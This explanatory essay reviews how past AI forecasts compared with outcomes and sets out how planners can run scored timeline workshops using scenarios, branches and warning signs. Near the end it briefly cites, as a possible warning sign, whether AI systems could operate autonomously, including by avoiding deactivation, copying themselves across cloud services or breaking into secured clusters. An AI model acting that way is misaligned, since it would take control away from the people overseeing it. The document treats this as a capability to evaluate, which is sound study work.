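| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers about 2054, Todd a 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

The outcomes of three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his ranges. In the two he missed, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

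Four of the six rows are forecasts for the end of 2026, which Todd scored in October. Those that AI has already exceeded were too low, but it is too early to tell whether any of the others are too high. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may be too high.

The company leaders' predictions are the hardest to compare with what happened, because the leaders didn't answer the panel's questions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions, but says more precise ones with intermediate steps would have been better. Without such steps, a scorer has to decide what a leader meant and whether a partial success counts. Todd's rule of thumb for leaders is therefore much less firm than his figures for the panel.

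### Checking the figures

Todd's figure for the time horizon slightly overstates AI's performance. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May rather than April, was 3 hours 6 minutes. Of the three groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, only the public had a median forecast below that. The superforecasters had the highest median, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking.

Later models have probably passed all three medians. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If recent models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, as The Information reported, their 80% horizon would be up to eight hours at the same ratio. But METR has added longer tasks since the panel answered, so the December figure may not be quite comparable.

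Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, though it is unclear by how much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published those forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, more than four years earlier than the median expert expected.

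GPT-5.2 earned that score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the set of problems changes. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% equals about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The 53% that Todd recorded as the outcome would be eight problems. The two recorded outcomes don't agree, but both are well above what the experts and Todd had forecast.

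Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that FrontierMath also changed, with an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Todd's 94% therefore comes from a different version of the test from the one he forecast. His conclusion still holds, because the best score had already reached about 40% before the update, above the 32% he expected a year later. Metaculus annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* on FrontierMath's hardest problems, so people who forecast those scores won't get a result.

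The revenue figures look sound. In *AI #190*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. This is close to the $65 billion that Todd gives for September.

The mathematics row depends on what counts as solving a problem. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that doing so could take several years. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If either result stands, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. The LEAP experts considered an easier event, and Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by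 2040. A proof by Claude and a human colleague fits that wording, but a strict scorer might not accept it as AI solving the problem.

Small differences in wording matter just as much when progress is less dramatic. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute reported in February 2026 that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human record on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July the institute thought AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. The superforecasters' prediction is still unresolved because it was about AI beating the human record, not drawing level, though the July assessment makes 2028 look late. In a separate contest on Metaculus, Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that human professionals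 were still ahead, but by a margin too small to be meaningful.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's numbers with reality and found that progress overall had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than through 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

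The scenario's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It had AI scoring 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The 0.65 also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. For the coding time horizon, the pace was 1.04 against a central version of their model but 0.66 against the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

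When events fall behind a scenario, that doesn't quite mean a forecast was wrong. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, though the other authors didn't necessarily share it. Progress has also caught up since. Todd, citing the group's later update, puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had moved further ahead.

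Metaculus forecasters have also made errors in this direction. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. The outcome was about 41%. A later Metaculus estimate, 42.4%, was very close. Most of the LEAP panel, forecasting a few months after February, underestimated performance on the test.

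Between 2025 and 2026, Metaculus forecasters also adopted a later date for "weakly general AI", a system that passes a fixed set of tests. The change means they came to think their earlier date was too soon, even while AI was progressing faster than the LEAP panel had forecast, but it doesn't measure how accurate the earlier date was. One hard test in the set could delay the date while AI improves at everything else.

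The boldest public predictions have done worst. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects such predictions, had settled five by September 2026. One was right, as AI won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too fast: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are rarely cautious, so its one-in-five success rate isn't typical of AI forecasts.

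Marking such predictions simply right or wrong can be misleading. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gives a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts like this, is:

- (p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. McLau scores 0.36, while someone who gave the event a 1% chance scores 0.0001, which is almost perfect. But if the September 2026 result stands, McLau was wrong by about nine months, and the AI researchers who said 2054 were wrong by decades.

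### Benchmarks and wider use

One possible summary is that AI passes tests sooner than people expect but changes the world later. Hanania argues something close to this in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and asks where the growth and the job losses are.

The best check is a survey in which the same people forecast both kinds of event for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

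| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
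| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The results don't fit the summary. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The worst underestimate was of AI revenue. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure and the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

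There are fewer forecasts of adoption. In Todd's comparison, AI's share of work tasks also exceeded what most people expected. The LEAP panel's estimate for November 2024 was already about 4% of working hours, so many forecasters may have stayed close to the last known number. Public concern was far lower than forecast, and effects on jobs fell far short of the boldest claims. So people have recently underestimated spending on AI and, by less, its use at work, while some have predicted upheaval much too soon. This conclusion rests on a handful of questions over about two years, which is too little evidence for a facilitator to move anyone's adoption dates.

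In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. But the researchers had generally overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. AI was already writing school essays, for example, while laundry folding remained unsolved. For people who train electricians, this gap between language and physical work may matter more than the gap between test performance and practical use.

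Accuracy on recent forecasts is also a poor guide to whose long-range dates to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform them by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, about a 2022 tournament, found that short-term accuracy is limited evidence of whose long-term risk estimates are most credible.

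### A scored list for a workshop

A facilitator can replace some of the past milestones with events that earlier forecasters misjudged. Participants date each card before they see either the forecast or the outcome, and the cards need a box for "hasn't happened". Here is a possible set:

| Card | Earlier forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 (Kokotajlo, in 2021) | Late 2022 |
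| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 (Kokotajlo, in 2021) | Late 2022 |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 (AI 2027) | October 2025 |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton) | Hasn't happened |

Kokotajlo's dates come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which says that he got most things right. Because of that record, participants can't dismiss his error as carelessness, so his dates make better cards than a foolish prediction would. The set has two forecasts that were too slow and two that were too fast. If all four had been too slow, participants would probably move their own dates earlier, whatever they believed about wiring robots.

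A planner might date the Diplomacy card 2025, then learn that AI won in late 2022 and that a careful forecaster had also said 2025. She may share his assumption that negotiation was harder for AI than it was, or she may have guessed because she had never heard of the result. The facilitator should ask which before drawing any conclusion, then ask whether she made the same assumption about any of the future cards. The radiologist card raises a different question, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A planner who expects wiring robots to replace electricians by 2033 might consider what else electricians do.

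The reveal belongs between the two private rounds, when participants already see the true dates of past milestones, so it adds only a few minutes. No trial has compared this list with an ordinary set of milestones.

The planners can build their own scored list by choosing a date, such as 31 December 2028, to reopen their record. For each future card, they would write down the chance that the event on it will have happened by then. On that date, they would score every card, including those whose events haven't happened.

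## Does the exercise change assumptions, and when does it mislead?

A timeline exercise could affect the course planners in three ways. They might notice an assumption, as the two colleagues did when they found that their forecasts for the arrival of wiring robots differed by 15 years. They might revise a date, or their college might change its plan and rewrite the course sooner. Any of these can happen without the others. Most of the evidence comes from debates and surveys about AI rather than from timeline exercises.

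### Noticing an assumption

The best evidence that discussion can uncover an assumption about pace comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, referred by the project's funder and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

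By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The project traced their disagreement to several beliefs, including how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant domain. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. That suggests part of the original disagreement was about timing. But the wider range of disasters could also have narrowed the gap, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the longer period.

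A 90-minute workshop can't go into this much depth, but it may get to the question of pace sooner because everyone has to write down dates. To check whether people learn anything, a facilitator could ask them to guess the group's median for each card before the placements go up. A planner who guesses 2031 for the wiring robot and then sees a median of 2038 has learned that her colleagues expect slower progress than she thought. This is useful even if nobody changes a date, and it's better evidence of learning than a feedback form saying that people enjoyed the session.

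### Revising a date

People who already hold firm views about AI rarely change them much in a debate. Participants in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had strong incentives to reconsider their views. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months of 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks in four stages. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

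The two groups still ended far apart on AI. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters at about 0.4%. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call it puzzling that forecasters with incentives to persuade each other didn't converge after exchanging millions of words. One explanation the organisers later considered is that people look for evidence confirming their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. If so, cards that can be checked within a year or two should change minds more than cards set in 2045.

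Both groups also finished the tournament underestimating how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked their forecasts for three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The experts had put the probability of the scores AI reached at 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%. A group can therefore argue carefully for months and still share a mistaken assumption about pace.

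In the 2023 project, the gap between the two groups narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They might have made the same change by following the news, without taking part in the project.

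Adversarial collaborations in science, in which disagreeing researchers design studies together, have had similarly mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24% reported no shift. Another 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's intuition held. In the same way, a planner in a timeline exercise might keep her date of 2039 but now say that it depends on the inspectors. A facilitator who compares only the dates from the two rounds would miss this change.

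Newcomers' views seem much easier to change. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity, then took questions and counterarguments from Kestin and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

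The event had no comparison group, one of the study's authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey also asked about risk rather than dates. Even so, the result is a warning to facilitators whose participants are new to AI. If a facilitator spends ten minutes explaining METR's chart and the participants all then bring their dates forward, they may have learned something or may have followed the only argument they heard. Kestin and Soares also found that the audience became more confident, most of all the people who had known only a little, so growing confidence doesn't show that a revised date is better.

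Dates can also move a long way without any workshop. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to 352 AI researchers who had answered an earlier one in 2016. Among the 49 people whose answers were matched, the group's even-odds date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the forecast wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

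With only 49 people, that shift wasn't statistically significant and could be chance. Meanwhile, researchers new to the survey gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for several nearer milestones, such as 2034 instead of 2059 for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller. Asking only whether people's "timelines" have got shorter would hide this difference, so a facilitator who brings a group back after three years should compare the dates card by card.

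Researchers need a comparison group to separate the effect of the exercise from the effects of news and chance. Neither Lifland and Griffin's workshop nor RAND's had one. In a simple trial, 24 people could date the future cards. A randomly chosen half would then see the true dates of the past milestones and discuss their placements, while the other half spent the same 40 minutes on something unrelated. Everyone would then date the future cards again. If the first half moved the wiring robot three years earlier on average and the second half moved it one year earlier, the exercise would account for about two years of the change.

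But a single trial of this size would miss most effects. If the changes in people's dates typically differed from their half's average by three years, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about three and a half years or more between the halves' averages. People who discuss their dates also influence one another, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with several groups.

### Changing a plan

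The UK Government Office for Science's scenarios for AI in 2030 show how an organisation's assumptions about pace can change. The office developed five scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. In June 2026 it replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which explains that AI's abilities, investment in AI and the use of AI had all grown greatly since 2023, and that geopolitics had changed.

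The new set has three trajectories for AI capabilities by 2030: progress slows, continues, or takes off. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on several uncertainties, including capability and adoption. These are the main changes that concern pace:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Companies find new uses for AI even if progress slows, and adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
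| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, so that progress slows instead of continuing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because many firms would have to use AI before it displaced so many workers |

The scale is relative to the present, and even a score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than in 2026. The fall from 3 to 1 is therefore not a sign that officials now expect less from AI. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, and in verifiable fields such as software it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

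The revised document still contains two very different figures for pace. Its introduction says that METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. An annex says that AI's ability to complete long tasks is doubling about every seven months across many domains. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from March 2024, it would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

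A task length of 12 hours in February 2026 would grow to about eight working months by January 2030 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 250 working years if it doubled every three months. The Government Office for Science says its scenarios aren't a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark, and the 250-year figure isn't a sound basis for planning. But two officials could read the same document and assume very different speeds without realising they differed, unless someone asked them to estimate dates for a few events.

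The revision is evidence that an organisation updated its assumptions after AI advanced. It doesn't show that a workshop caused the update, because the office also drew on desk research and peer review. It also doesn't show that any department changed a plan, although the office says departments have used the scenarios to test their policies.

The most detailed example of such use comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its strategies. The department assumed that AI would become highly capable, reasoning that the important questions for health and care were how the UK would use such AI and who would benefit. It therefore chose three of the five scenarios and left out the two in which progress slows. The case study describes how the department built its versions and checked them in interviews, but does not mention any policy that changed as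 a result.

Leaving out the slow scenarios may be sensible when testing how the health service would cope with very capable AI, but such a test can't show which investments would be wasted if that AI came late. The course planners would be making the same choice if they discussed only the wiring robot arriving in 2030 and ignored the colleague who wrote 2039.

To show that the exercise changed their plan, the planners would need to record the plan before the exercise, the plan after it, and the reason for any change. A note such as "we moved the rewrite from 2030 to 2028 because site trials could start next year" would let someone check the reason later, but it wouldn't prove that the new plan was better.

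### Dates that seem out of anyone's hands

A row of dates can make AI advances seem certain to arrive on schedule whatever anyone does. This objection to fixed dates for AGI came up at the Foresight Institute's 2017 meeting. If the planners write "2033: a robot wires a new house", they may spend the afternoon preparing for 2033 without asking who could speed up or delay the technology.

The remedy is to add decisions to the timeline and draw a branch for each outcome. Suppose the planners add a card for 2028 that reads "the building regulator starts writing rules for robot wiring". One of them thinks robots will wire a tenth of new houses by 2036 if this happens and by 2043 if it doesn't. The seven-year difference is her estimate of the decision's effect. Someone who writes the same date on both branches thinks the decision won't change the timing, which is also worth discussing.

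The Government Office for Science suggests three kinds of shock that could supply more branches: a policy fails when people expected it to work, a trend stops when they expected it to continue, or something unexpected happens. Its scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so officials can test what difference one would make. Similarly, Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Stating such a condition on the card keeps people from mistaking it for a prediction.

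The planners have little influence over some things on the wall, such as when a laboratory first builds a wiring robot, and branches that suggest otherwise would be misleading. The planners have more say over whether their graduates can supervise one, so the branches should focus on decisions that they, or people they can influence, will make.

### Old technologies and new ones

A facilitator who shows how long electricity or the internet took to spread may encourage people to assume AI will take as long. In the methodology for its scenarios *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that several features of advanced AI "limit the utility of historical analogies": its unprecedented rate of improvement, its ability to help develop better AI, and its uncertain geopolitics and governance.

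This objection also applies to AI's own past. If AI systems now speed up AI research, the six and a half years between AlphaGo and ChatGPT may be a poor guide to how long the next change of that size will take. Participants shouldn't use the gaps between past cards to estimate future ones.

Comparisons with past technologies can still help to test what someone believes. The joiner left ten years between the first AI article in a leading journal and AI producing half of the articles. The facilitator can ask which technology he had in mind and why AI should spread at the same speed. The Government Office for Science's five scenarios offer some useful comparisons. AI spreads as slowly as electrification in Slow Burn, about as fast as the internet in Open Frontier, and as fast as smartphones in Augmented Growth. In the other two, it spreads faster than any of these technologies did.

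If the joiner chose smartphones, someone might object that people bought those for themselves, while a journal's editors would have to agree to accept AI articles. He may still keep his ten years, but for a reason about journals. If his only reason is that smartphones took about that long, he has extrapolated, and the group should give his date less weight.

### One line, one future

Everyone may start treating the finished timeline as what will happen, even though they disagreed about it an hour earlier. The group can avoid this by drawing several timelines, each under a different assumption about pace. For example, each planner could date the future cards three times, once for each of the Government Office for Science's trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

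A dozen people placing five future cards on three lines produce 180 dates if they give only middle dates, which are enough here, and 540 if they also mark the 10% and 90% points. If a card stays in roughly the same place on all three lines, the planners can prepare for that event whichever line turns out to be right. If the wiring robot moves from 2045 to 2030 while a licensing rule stays at 2036, the robots could be available for six years before anyone is licensed to supervise them.

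Drawing several lines can still leave out possibilities. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, so its team discarded the combinations it found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It discarded futures in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race without AI having automated AI research. That may be reasonable, but it assumes that the automation has to come before the arms race. A workshop should list the lines it decided not to draw.

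The three lines also aren't necessarily equally likely. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no probabilities for its scenarios. If the planners need to choose between options, each planner should estimate how likely each line is, preferably before hearing anyone else's answer.

### Suitable and unsuitable uses

The method is useful at the start of a discussion, when people have only said that AI is moving "fast" and need something more specific to disagree about. It also helps a group find out where its members differ before they argue about a plan. Neither use requires the dates to be right or anyone to change their mind.

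Another good use is choosing warning signs, meaning events in the near future that would make people move their dates. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 project spent much of their time looking for these. They wanted questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk as much as possible. A good sign has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind, which a group can estimate roughly as follows:

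- expected movement = q × (years moved if the event happens) + (1 − q) × (years moved if it doesn't)

Here q is the chance that the event happens by its deadline, and the formula counts movement in either direction as positive. Suppose a planner who expects the wiring robot in 2033 gives a 40% chance that robots will be wiring rooms on a trial site by the end of 2027. She would move her date to 2030 if they are and to 2035 if they aren't, so her expected movement is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2, or 2.4 years. A robot wiring a whole house by then would move her date by six years, but she gives it only a 2% chance and wouldn't change her date if it didn't happen. The expected movement from that event is about 0.1 years, so wiring on the trial site is the better sign to watch.

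A warning sign is unlikely to end a deep disagreement. One of the best that the 2023 project found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic. That sign was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own, including by avoiding deactivation. A reader then asked whether this meant copying themselves across ordinary cloud services or breaking into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder. Warning signs therefore need resolution criteria as clear as those for any other card.

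The exercise is not suitable for producing forecasts that people will rely on. Even the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI's progress, and twelve workshop participants have no reason to expect to do better. If the college has to commit money based on a date, the planners should consult current forecasts from people whose past predictions have been scored, then use their own timeline to decide what they would do if those forecasts were five years too early or too late.
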